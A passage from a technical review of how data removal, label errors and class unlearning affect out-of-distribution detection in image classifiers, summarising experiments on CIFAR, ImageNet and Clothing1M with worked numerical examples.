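- The detector still uses class means, a feature bank or a threshold from the old network.

A moved line or an outdated threshold can spoil the result even if the network is as good as before.

### A different line between known and unknown

AUROC compares pairs of images. If a test mixes two groups of unknown images, the overall figure is therefore the average of the two separate figures, weighted by the number of images in each group. Let $q$ be the share of unknown test images that come from the removed class. Then

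$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{removed}}$$

Suppose images of the nine remaining animals outrank the old unknown images, such as buses, 95% of the time, but outrank horses only 50% of the time. If the test contains as many horses as old unknown images, the pooled AUROC is (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725. An evaluator could produce the same drop from 0.95 without changing the network, by moving the horse images from the known list to the unknown list. With one horse for every nine old unknown images, the pooled AUROC would be 0.905, so the size of the drop depends on the mixture the evaluator chose.

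The set of known images changes too. Suppose horses were the weakest class, with horse images outranking the old unknown images only 77% of the time, against 95% for the other nine classes. With equal numbers of images per class, removing horses raises AUROC on the old unknown images from 0.932 to 0.95, even though the classifier handles the other nine classes no better than before. Adding a class moves images from the unknown set to the known set, so if goats become a known class, rejecting a goat image becomes an error instead of a success.

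### Features the network no longer has

Retraining without a class can also change which features the network learns. How much this matters depends on what the detector responds to. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that a detector based on the maximum logit mostly responds to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. An image of an unknown class contains fewer of the patterns associated with any known class, so it activates fewer features with positive weights, and its largest logit is low. On this account, a bus gets a low score because it has no mane, hooves or fur. Its wheels contribute little because telling the training classes apart did not require features for wheels.

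A made-up example shows how removing one class could make a network worse at rejecting unknown inputs that resemble another. Suppose the logit for "horse" is 2 × (four legs) + 4 × (mane). A horse has both features and gets 6, while an unknown deer has only the legs and gets 2. The network learns to use the mane partly because the training data includes cows, which also have four legs. Without cows or any other four-legged class, it could separate horses from birds and fish by the legs alone, with a logit of 6 × (four legs). The horse and the deer would then both get 6, while accuracy on the remaining classes would be unaffected.

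Dietterich and Guyer first looked at how many features an image activates. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, known images had about ten features with a value above 1, while images from the four held-out classes had about six. This agrees with Vaze and colleagues' observation that unknown images have shorter feature vectors.

They then checked whether the missing features describe the object or the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To find the features that respond to the object, they blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which features' activations fell. In the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to the object and have positive weights accounted for a drop of 6.2 relative to the average known image,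 while all the other features they classified accounted for 1.3. Across all 857 unknown images, these positive features explained nearly all the variation in the score. The test can miss features that respond only to an object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline intact.

One of the hypothesis's three predictions was that covering up a known object would make it look unknown. In the same network, blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67% to 54%. Another was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features relevant to each class. It did so in all their tests, including by 88% to 60% on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes. But this result does not hold generally, so it is weak support for the hypothesis. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024), a study of wrong training labels, the Mahalanobis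 distance reached 96% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and the maximum logit 91%. The unknown images in that study came from other collections and mostly looked very different from the known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found the Mahalanobis distance ahead on NINCO.

The prediction most relevant to removing data is that training on extra classes improves the detection of unknown ones. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown. They trained one network on the ten known classes alone and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. In both cases the detector used the maximum logit over the same ten known classes, so the division between known and unknown did not change. Over five random choices of classes, the extra training raised mean AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The features also became more specialised. With ten classes, every feature was active on at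 least a fifth of the known images, while with 90 classes many were active on far fewer.

Conversely, the result suggests that removing many classes could weaken rejection for the classes that remain, but it does not show how much removing a single class would weaken it. The larger network also trained on nine times as many images, so the gain may partly reflect the amount of data. Both networks trained from scratch, whereas a network edited after training may keep features it learned from the deleted images. The later unlearning experiments test this more directly.

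An image can contain something new and still look familiar to the classifier. A photograph of a horse beside an unknown machine activates all the horse features, so the machine goes unnoticed. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that methods relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not capture. A different failure occurs when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. The image has most of the expected features and gets a confident wrong label, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". A removed class that resembled a remaining one would probably be mislabelled this way.

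Dietterich and Guyer think this reliance on familiarity is probably inherent in learning features from data that lack the new classes. Even after the classifier had trained on 80 extra classes, images of unknown classes activated fewer features than images of known classes did.

### Larger logits and different clusters

The average feature value in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment rose from 0.34 with ten training classes to 0.51 with 90. They attribute this to the classification loss, and a short calculation shows why. If the correct class has logit $z$ and the other $K-1$ classes have logits of 0, the probability of the correct class is

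$$p = \frac{e^z}{e^z + K - 1}$$

If all other logits are 0, a logit of 5 gives a probability of 94% with ten classes but only 63% with 90. Reaching 94% with 90 classes requires a logit of 7.3. Training on more classes therefore favours larger logits, and removing classes weakens this effect.

A change in the size of the logits does not necessarily affect AUROC, but larger logits can raise the scores of many unknown images above a threshold set on the old network.

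Wrong labels also change the size of the logits. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared errors spread evenly over all images with errors concentrated in particular classes or kinds of image. Evenly spread errors gave the network no pattern to learn, so it became less confident about all known images, and their logits were low and close together. Concentrated errors let it stay confident where the labels were reliable, which left the logits higher and more spread out. When the share of wrong labels was the same, the classifiers had similar accuracy, but their detectors did not perform equally well. The number of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict how correcting them will affect detection.

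### Stored values that no longer match the network

Changes to the features have a further effect on detectors that keep values from training. Take a single class whose mean feature vector is (10, 0), a known image at (10, 1) and an unknown image at (18, 0). After an edit, suppose every feature has half its former value. The distances to the class mean are then:

| | Known image | Unknown image |
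|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 8 |
| After the edit, with the old mean | 5.02 | 1 |
| After the edit, with a recomputed mean | 0.5 | 4 |

With the old mean, the detector ranks the unknown image above the known one. Relative to their size, the features still separate the two images as well as before, and recomputing the mean restores the correct order. An evaluator who doesn't recompute it could report severe damage when there is none.

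Old values are even less useful if the owners retrain from scratch. Rotating all feature vectors and the last layer's weights in the same way leaves every logit unchanged, so retraining need not reproduce the old orientation, and the same class may end up in a quite different direction. A nearest-neighbour detector's feature bank becomes outdated for the same reason. If the bank still contains vectors from the removed horse pictures, the detector can also keep accepting horses as familiar.

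Recomputing class statistics requires labelled images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested whether those labels must be correct by comparing a large training set containing label errors with a small, correctly labelled validation set. For CIFAR-100, the validation set had only 1,000 images for 100 classes. OpenMax and the two main versions of the Mahalanobis distance worked better with the large set, even when over 30% of its labels were wrong. GRAM worked slightly better with the validation set. The features came from the current network in both cases, so the result supports using more data, but not keeping statistics from an old network.

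### What wrong labels did to 20 detectors

In their main experiment, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how these effects combine when only the labels change. They used CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites. All four have both correct labels and real-world labels, and between 9% and 40% of the real-world labels were wrong. Human annotators made the errors in the CIFAR labels, while those in Clothing1M came from the shopping sites. For each set of real errors, the researchers also created two artificial sets with the same error rate, one with errors spread evenly and one in which particular classes were confused as often as in the real-world labels.

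This gave 22 sets of labels. They trained three types of network three times on each set, and saved each network at its best validation accuracy and again at the end of training, which made 396 classifiers. They then ran 20 detectors on every classifier, using seven collections of unknown images, including house numbers, food and satellite pictures. The test labels were always correct.

On CIFAR-10, even 9% wrong training labels lowered the median AUROC by more than 5%. The table gives each detector's best AUROC across network types, repetitions and saved versions. About 40% of the labels were wrong in the CIFAR-10 columns and 38% in the Clothing1M columns.

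| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: real errors | CIFAR-10: even errors | Clothing1M: clean | Clothing1M: real errors | Clothing1M: even errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 91.3 | 82.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| Maximum logit | 91.3 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 92.4 |
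| GRAM | 94.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

All five detectors became worse on CIFAR-10. On Clothing1M, real label errors lowered the score for maximum softmax by more than 11 points but raised the score for Mahalanobis distance by almost 4. Four of the 20 detectors had a higher best result with the real errors than with clean labels. Each best result comes from 18 classifiers trained on the same set of labels, so part of a rise could be due to one unusually lucky classifier, and these results do not show that wrong labels help.

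Across the whole study, most detectors coped better with real errors than with evenly spread ones. But in the best results on Clothing1M, 15 of the 20 detectors coped better with evenly spread errors.

Part of the overall damage comes from misclassified known images. For maximum softmax, the median AUROC between these images and unknown ones was about 50%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Overall AUROC therefore falls as wrong training labels make misclassified images more common. Only GRAM, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, and ViM, which combines logits with features, had a median of at least 60% for separating misclassified images from unknown ones.

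Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested a network already trained on ImageNet, instead of one trained from scratch. They trained it further on half of the classes in a set of bird or aircraft pictures and used the other half as unknowns, so the unknown images resembled the known ones. Evenly spread errors again made detection worse, and it was worse still when the known and unknown classes looked more alike.

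Almost all detectors did better with the network saved at its best validation accuracy than with the one from the end of training. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so stopping early avoids some of the harm. Correctly labelled but unusual images may do similar harm.

### Making a network forget unusual images

*Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports that a network can be better at detecting unknown images partway through training than at the end. In a CIFAR-10 network trained for 100 passes over the data, detection was already good after about 60. After that, the energy scores of known and unknown images overlapped more and more. Accuracy on known test images kept improving, so this was not ordinary overfitting. *Unleashing Mask* attributes the growing overlap to atypical training images, such as objects with unclear outlines on cluttered backgrounds, which the network learns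 last. Learning them makes the features more varied and the network more confident about unknown images.

To check this, the researchers took the network after 60 passes, picked training images with either high or low loss, and trained it further on one group or the other. The high-loss images were atypical in that the network misclassified most of them. Across two datasets, two types of network and three group sizes, FPR95 was lower after training on the typical, low-loss images in all 12 comparisons, by between half a point and more than 14 points. But training on typical images could still leave FPR95 higher than in the fully trained network. In one CIFAR-10 comparison with 200 images per group, it was 60% after training on typical images and 62% after atypical ones, compared with 43% for the fully trained network. The test shows that atypical images did more harm in small groups, but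 it doesn't show that leaving them out of the original training would help.

The method itself never picks out particular images to forget. It works in three steps:

1. Switch off a random selection of the finished network's weights. This mostly affects atypical images, which depend more on the exact weights.
2. Measure the weakened network's average loss on the training images, $\hat\ell$, and use it as a target.
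3. Continue training the original network with the objective below, where $\ell$ is its current loss.

$$L_{\text{UM}} = |\ell - \hat\ell| + \hat\ell$$

The last term is a constant. In the ImageNet experiment, the target loss was about 0.6. If the current loss is 0.1, a training step raises it, which makes the network fit its training images less well. If the loss is 1.0, a step lowers it. The loss should settle near the target, and the network should by then have forgotten the images that were hardest to learn.

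A variant called UMAP leaves the original weights alone and learns which of them to switch off for detection. The full network still names the images, so its accuracy does not change, but classifying and scoring an image then takes two passes. With the energy score, the results were:

| Known images | Version | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 92.1% | 42.7% | 94.0% |
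| CIFAR-10 | Unleashing Mask | 93.7% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | UMAP | 94.0% | 30.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 76.3% | 78.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unleashing Mask | 76.2% | 74.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | UMAP | 75.6% | 72.2% | 74.9% |

Forgetting clearly helped on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lowered FPR95 by about 4 points and left AUROC almost unchanged, but it also reduced accuracy by 10 points, which is a poor trade-off for most systems. UMAP avoided the loss of accuracy but slightly lowered AUROC. On ImageNet, the main method reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 57% to 47%. UMAP reduced it only to 55%, and on the textures collection it made FPR95 worse, raising it from 50% to 64%.

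The effect also depended on how the network was trained to reject unknown inputs. On CIFAR-10, combining the method with Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.2%, but combining it with energy training on outliers raised FPR95 from 18.8% to 24.4%.

Some of the benefit may not need forgetting. In a second type of CIFAR-10 network, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58% to 50%. UMAP also lowered it to 50%, and the main method lowered it to 40%. In Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiments, recipes with more passes over the data gave higher AUROC, so a peak partway through training does not mean that shorter training is better. Those experiments compared finished training runs, while *Unleashing Mask* compared stages of a single run.

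This kind of forgetting also differs from machine unlearning, because the researchers did not choose a forget set or try to match a network trained without particular images. The results show that partial forgetting can improve detection, but not that deleting a given person's pictures, or a whole class, will do so.

### The number of classes

Removing or adding a whole class changes the length of the class list. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a simple mathematical case in which a longer list makes detection harder. In this 2021 paper's model, each known class is a Gaussian cloud whose centre lies at distance $\alpha$ from the centre of the unknown images and $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ from every other class. The score is a sum with one term per class, and each term is larger the closer an image is to that class. Leaving out a constant factor, the average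 score of known images exceeds that of unknown ones by

$$D(k) = 1 + (k-1)\,e^{-\alpha^2/2} - k\,e^{-\alpha^2/4}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha = 4$, the gap is 0.82 for ten classes and 0.10 for 50. Each extra class adds more to the scores of unknown images than to those of existing known ones, because its centre is closer to the unknown images. A smaller average gap does not by itself prove that the ranking is worse, and the model assumes that new classes never improve the features.

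*MOS* (2021) tested the effect of adding classes on real photographs, going from 50 ImageNet classes to 1,000. With a fixed number of training images per class, maximum softmax probability became much worse at rejecting iNaturalist plants, with FPR95 rising by 42 points. In a second series, the total stayed at 35,000 images, so the number per class fell from 700 to 35, and FPR95 rose by 57 points. The larger rise suggests that having fewer images per class does harm beyond that of adding classes.

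On photographs from Places, FPR95 in the second series rose from 14% to 88% as the list of classes grew. Some of that increase may come from known objects in the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet's thousand classes in most of their Places sample, and a list of 50 classes would overlap with far fewer pictures. Almost none of the iNaturalist images have this problem, so it cannot explain the rise there. The rise on Places was smaller, at 39 points, for a detector that sorted the classes into groups.

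These results seem to contradict Dietterich and Guyer's, in which 80 extra classes improved detection. The results differ because Dietterich and Guyer used the extra pictures to improve the features but ignored the extra outputs when scoring. *MOS* counted every added class as known, which gave unknown images another class to be mistaken for. Retiring a class could therefore help detection by shortening the list of known classes and harm it by removing useful training pictures. The net effect will depend on the classes involved.

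Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' clean-label results include comparisons in which the list of labels changes but the training pictures stay the same. CIFAR-100 has a fine set of 100 labels and a coarse set that merges them into 20. Judged by their best results, 12 of the 20 detectors did better with the coarse labels and eight with the fine ones. For the maximum logit, AUROC was 82.7% with 20 classes and 81.5% with 100. The number of labels alone made little difference here, perhaps because the merged classes still covered the same kinds of object.

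Evidence from outside image classification is mixed too. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared training on two classes of brain signal with training on three. The energy score worked better with two classes on one dataset and with three on another, and a third dataset showed no significant difference for any method.

### Uneven classes and pruned training sets

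Deleting pictures can also leave some classes much smaller than others. Suppose the classifier was trained on 900 pictures of horses and 900 of goats, and deletion requests then remove 800 of the goat pictures. For an image that fits both classes equally well, the loss used to be lowest when the two logits were equal. It is now lowest when "horse" gets nine times the probability of "goat", which requires the horse logit to be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher. The remaining goats may therefore get lower scores, and the system may reject more of them. This is an inference from the loss function, and its size is unknown because none of the experiments described here varied only the class balance.

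Pruning removes training images, usually to save computation, but keeps all the classes, so the division between known and unknown classes stays the same. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023) removed 30% of the ImageNet training images and tested detection on ImageNet-O, which contains images from classes outside the usual thousand. The detection result rose from 21.98% to 22.61%. The paper suggests that pruning kept the network from overfitting to easy and noisy images. An improvement of 0.6 points on one test set is too small to support that explanation, but it does show that removing almost a third of the images need not cause a large drop. The method also selected which images to remove, whereas deletion requests are made without considering how the images affect the network.

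Other research on pruning uses "out-of-distribution" more broadly, so it can look more relevant than it is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found that a network trained on 60% of ImageNet had almost the same accuracy on 17 out-of-distribution datasets as one trained on all of it. Those datasets test covariate shift, such as distortions and unfamiliar styles, not the rejection of unknown classes.

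## Removing a class and what then happens to its images

The wildlife camera still photographs horses after the owners of the animal classifier remove the horse class. In most unlearning research, the goal is for the edited network to treat these pictures as the retrained reference would, meaning a network trained from scratch without any horses. This can conflict with the goal of an open-set system, which should reject the pictures because horses are now an unknown class.

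### Imitating retraining or rejecting the image

A network may confidently label images from a class it was not trained on. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, retrained a network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles. It tended to label automobiles as trucks, the most similar remaining class.

A small example shows when this happens. Suppose a classifier has the classes cow, bird and horse, and its owners delete the horse output. Two photographs of horses then change as follows:

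| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cow, bird and horse | (4, 0, 6) | (1, 1, 6) |
| Top probability before the deletion | Horse, 0.879 | Horse, 0.987 |
| Remaining logits | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Top probability after the deletion | Cow, 0.982 | Cow and bird tied, 0.5 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.9 | Accepted as a cow | Rejected |

Before the deletion, the same threshold would have rejected image A and accepted image B, so both decisions have reversed. Deleting class $f$ divides each remaining probability by what is left after removing the probability of $f$:

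$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_f}$$

Image A originally had a probability of only 0.119 for "cow", but that was nearly all of the 0.121 not assigned to "horse". With "horse" removed, the system therefore gives this image of a horse a probability of nearly 1 for "cow".

The maximum logit, by contrast, falls from 6 to 4 for image A and from 6 to 1 for image B. Deleting an output can never raise the maximum logit or the energy score, so these scores are safer than softmax probability when the owners only delete one. Whether the classifier rejects image A still depends on how large the logits are for real images of cows and birds.

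Suppose the retrained reference also gives image A a 98% probability of being a cow and 2% of being a bird. An edited network that gave each class 50% would make the image easy to reject, but it would imitate the reference poorly. Wang and colleagues measure imitation with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that do not overlap, and here it would be 0.48. The reference also gives no class a high probability for image B, so a network that imitated it well would make that image easy to reject.

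Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an edited network could give image A the logits (1, −3) and still match the reference's probabilities. A detector that uses the maximum logit could then reject the image, but one that uses only the probabilities could not. But if the reference system would have accepted image A, the rejection would show that the two systems differ.

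The most dependable way to reject horses may be to keep the horse output and report "unknown" whenever that output has the largest logit. This would reject both images in the example, but the network would still recognise horses, so it would not have forgotten them.

The right aim depends on why the owners removed the class. In face recognition, each person may be a separate class. If someone withdraws consent, a system that treats their face differently from other strangers' faces could reveal that it was once trained on their images, which is a reason to imitate the reference. A shop that removes a discontinued product doesn't have this privacy concern and mainly needs to avoid wrong labels.

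### Where each method sends the forgotten images

Gradient ascent, which *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) lists among the methods that need no retained data, raises the classification loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. This reduces the probability of the forgotten class without specifying which class should gain. The gradient nevertheless favours some classes over others. If a step of size $\eta$ acted directly on the logits of a forgotten image, it would change them by

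$$\Delta z_f = -\eta\,(1-p_f) \qquad\qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\, p_k \quad (k \neq f)$$

For image A and a step of size 1, "cow" would gain 0.119 and "bird" only 0.002. The most similar class gains the most, so the prediction moves towards a confident wrong label. This is only a tendency, because real training changes weights that all images share.

The random-label method gives each forgotten image an arbitrary label and trains the network on it. If the labels are spread evenly over the remaining classes and the network cannot memorise them, the loss is lowest when the network gives those classes equal probabilities. Outlier Exposure sets the same target for its outlier images, so a softmax threshold should reject many forgotten images. SalUn also uses random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

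Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, analyse gradient ascent in an idealised network. They assume that all images of a class have the same feature vector $\mu_k$, that these class vectors are equally far apart, and that unlearning changes only the last layer. The new weight vectors are then

$$w_f = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_f \qquad\qquad w_k \propto \alpha\,\mu_k + \beta\,\mu_f \quad (k \neq f)$$

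where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The weights of the forgotten class now point away from its own images, so its logit for them is negative. By symmetry, all the remaining classes have the same logit for these images, so with nine animals left and the horse output deleted, each would get 11%. Real classes are not equally far apart, however. An automobile resembles a truck more than a frog, so its remaining logits need not be equal.

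Boundary unlearning has two versions. *Boundary shrinking* alters each forgotten image slightly to find the nearest other class, then trains the network to label the original image as that class. The network should then confidently assign forgotten images to similar classes. *Boundary expanding* adds an output to the last layer and trains the network to assign forgotten images to it. If the owners keep this output, it works like a "none of these" class trained only on horses. If they delete it, the label comes from the remaining logits, as in the example.

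*Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* (Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, 2024) introduced SCAR, which moves the feature vector of each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class, measured with a modified Mahalanobis distance. To preserve accuracy without the retained data, SCAR also trains the edited network to copy the original one on out-of-distribution images. DUCK, a related method, moves the features towards the nearest wrong class centre.

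SCAR could be a poor match for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, because it reduces much the same distance that the detector uses to recognise unknown images. For example, if SCAR reduced a horse's squared distance from the cow mean from 16 to 1, the detector would treat the horse as a typical cow. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a measured result.

Other methods train the network towards the probabilities that deleting the output would give. In reweighted fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues compute $q_k$ with the formula above for each forgotten image and train the network to reproduce it. DELETE, the method in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), also sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and preserves the relative sizes of the others. A network trained to match these probabilities would give the same 98% for "cow" on image A.

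Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, leave the network unchanged and filter its probabilities. OSR, short for output space redistribution, works in three steps:

1. Average the probability vectors of some images of the class to be removed.
2. For a new image, remove the part of its probability vector that points in the direction of this average. A small amount $r$ usually remains for the removed class.
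3. Divide $r$ among the other classes in fixed shares $d_k$, which the same sample of images supplies, and rescale the result to add up to 1.

Before the final rescaling, class $k$ receives

$$q_k \propto r\,d_k + \frac{1-r}{1-p_f}\,p_k$$

If $r$ is zero, this has the same effect as deleting the output. For image A, with an assumed average of (0.1, 0, 0.9) for horses, $r$ is about −0.002 and "cow" again gets 98%.

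Peng and colleagues contrast OSR with OpenMax, which also redistributes the outputs of a finished network. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class and moves probability to it, while OSR removes a class and divides its probability among the known classes. OSR therefore has no built-in way to reject forgotten images. The network behind the filter still recognises horses, the removed class, so anyone with access to the unfiltered outputs can use it to identify them.

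Peng and colleagues measured how closely OSR matched retraining using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. After they removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, OSR's divergence from the retrained network was 0.18 on images of retained classes and 1.08 on images of the removed class. The figures were 0.57 and 1.66 for UNSIR, which damages the forgotten class with specially generated noise and then repairs the network on retained data. When they removed seven of the ten classes, however, UNSIR came closer to the retrained network on forgotten images, with a divergence of 0.81 against 2.19 for OSR. Matching the retrained network is therefore much easier on retained images than on forgotten ones.

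### Treating a forgotten class as unknown

CLUE aims explicitly to make forgotten images look out-of-distribution. Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues, in *CLUE*, designed it for small devices that no longer hold the retained data. Training uses only the forget set $D_f$ and has two objectives. One lowers the energy score of forgotten images by reducing the sum of their exponentials:

$$L_E = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

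The other uses the original network as a teacher. The teacher receives an image from the forget set with strong noise added, the edited network receives the same image without the noise, and training brings the edited network's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The edited network should learn to treat a clean picture of a horse as the original treats a badly corrupted one. To protect the retained classes, CLUE changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

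The energy term lowers the overall logit level, while the teacher term controls only the probabilities. Unlike the outlier training of Liu and colleagues, the energy term has no lower limit at which the penalty stops. Sayyed and colleagues expect the retrained reference to treat forgotten images like any other out-of-distribution images. But the reference may label them confidently, as it does with automobiles and trucks, so CLUE's lower scores need not match the reference's behaviour.

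In plots for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, forgotten and retained images had indistinguishable energy scores before unlearning, but the forgotten images scored lower afterwards. This is direct evidence that unlearning can make a forgotten class easier to reject, though the plots do not give an error rate. The CIFAR-10 scores all lay around 2.36 before unlearning and ranged up to about 40 afterwards, so the change in their absolute size may not be meaningful.

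CLUE only partly removed the chosen class, birds, from this ResNet-20. Accuracy fell to 10.5% on bird images and was 89.7% on test images of the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 90.2% for the retrained reference. With a larger vision transformer, CLUE's accuracy was 2.0% on birds and 95.9% on the retained classes. Boundary expanding reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but accuracy on the retained classes was only 85.1%. Boundary shrinking gave 4.7% on birds and 89.6% on the retained classes.

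In the ResNet-20, removing CLUE's teacher term raised accuracy on forgotten images from 10.5% to 16.7%, and removing the energy term raised it to 13.0%. Without the restriction on which weights could change, forgetting was complete, but accuracy on the retained test images fell to 51.3%. TFER, which the next section covers, also tries to push forgotten classes into the region that the system rejects.

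### Traces in the remaining probabilities

Zero accuracy on a forgotten class means only that the network never ranks that class first. Wang and colleagues devised a test based on the most similar remaining class. They removed automobiles from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other retained classes using only the network's probability for "truck". They applied this classifier to automobile images and counted those it did not classify as trucks. The reference network, retrained without automobiles, confuses them with trucks, so a high count shows that the edited network behaves differently.

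The table compares this test with two others, in percent. A standard membership test measures the share of forgotten training images that an attacker mistakes for images the network never trained on. U-LIRA, a stronger test, measures how often an attacker can tell an unlearned network from a retrained one, and its ideal result is 50%. The accuracy and standard test results are averages over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

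| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Standard membership test | Automobiles that do not look like trucks | U-LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | – |
| Reweighted fine-tuning, two layers | 0 | 96.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Boundary unlearning | 0 | 85.9 | 19.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retained data | 0 | 96.5 | 22.1 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.1 | 96.7 | 75.9 | 84.5 |
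| SalUn | 0 | 96.3 | 76.8 | 97.5 |
| Random labels | 0 | 95.0 | 80.7 | 96.8 |

SalUn seems successful on the first two measures, but the attacker in the U-LIRA test could almost always distinguish it from retraining. Even for the best method in that test, the attacker could do so 68% of the time. The test used three unlearned and three retrained networks to prepare the attack, a small sample given how much retrained networks can differ.

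The paper is also inconsistent about how the truck test was set up and what a detected "member" means. This report follows the main text, whose description fits the finding that the retrained reference labels automobiles as trucks. Updating the whole network with the reweighted targets gave 51% on this test, although its total variation distance from the reference was 0.025, almost the same as the 0.023 from updating two layers. A small average distance therefore does not guarantee a good result on the truck test.

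A system that rejected automobiles by giving them a low probability for every class would do badly on the truck test, because it would not treat them as trucks. If the aim is rejection, a high count is therefore not necessarily a fault. But a high count does not prove that rejection works, because a network could confidently label an automobile as a ship.

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, also reports that retrained networks label automobiles as trucks. It proposes an attack based on the probabilities of related classes and a method that shifts probability towards similar classes. Its findings and general approach match those of Wang and colleagues, but its title and the names of the attack and method differ. This is unconfirmed, but it is probably a later version of the same work, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

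Another test asks whether the true label remains among the likely ones. Shi, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning*, use conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. It uses separate labelled images to choose a cutoff $\hat q$ so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The set for a new image contains every class with

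$$1 - p_k \le \hat q$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, for example, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. A photograph of a horse that gets 60% for "cow" and 30% for "horse" is misclassified, but its set still includes "horse".

One experiment made a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of its CIFAR-10 training images, drawn from all ten classes. After fine-tuning on the retained data, the model misclassified 192 of the 5,000 forgotten images, but the prediction set still contained the true label for 58.3% of those 192. This share was 45.5% for the random-label method and 30.6% for the retrained reference model. When half the training images were removed, the reference model's share rose to 57.3%.

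Shi and colleagues call such cases fake unlearning. But the retrained reference never saw the forgotten images, so its sets must reflect what it learned from other images of the same classes. These results are also of little use for understanding the removal of a whole class, because once the owners delete the class's output, its label cannot appear in any set. The empty sets would be more relevant to rejection. A set is empty exactly when the highest probability is below $1-\hat q$, so rejecting images with empty sets is the same as using a softmax threshold.

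### Classes that survive in the features

The probabilities can change completely while the features stay the same. Gao and colleagues removed one class from a CIFAR-10 network by using random labels to retrain only the last layer, which left the features exactly as they were in the original network. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than the 92.9% they obtained by updating the whole network.

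To measure what remains in the features, they froze the edited network and trained a new last layer, called a *linear probe*, on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent. The networks' own accuracy on these classes was 5.5% or less after each of the four unlearning methods shown. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original network's on forgotten images and match them on retained ones.

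| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class removed | TinyImageNet, 20 classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a network retains what it learned about the class. The reference network was retrained without the removed CIFAR-10 class, yet the probe recognised that class 77% of the time. Features that separate the other nine classes also help identify the tenth, and the probe is trained on labelled images of it.

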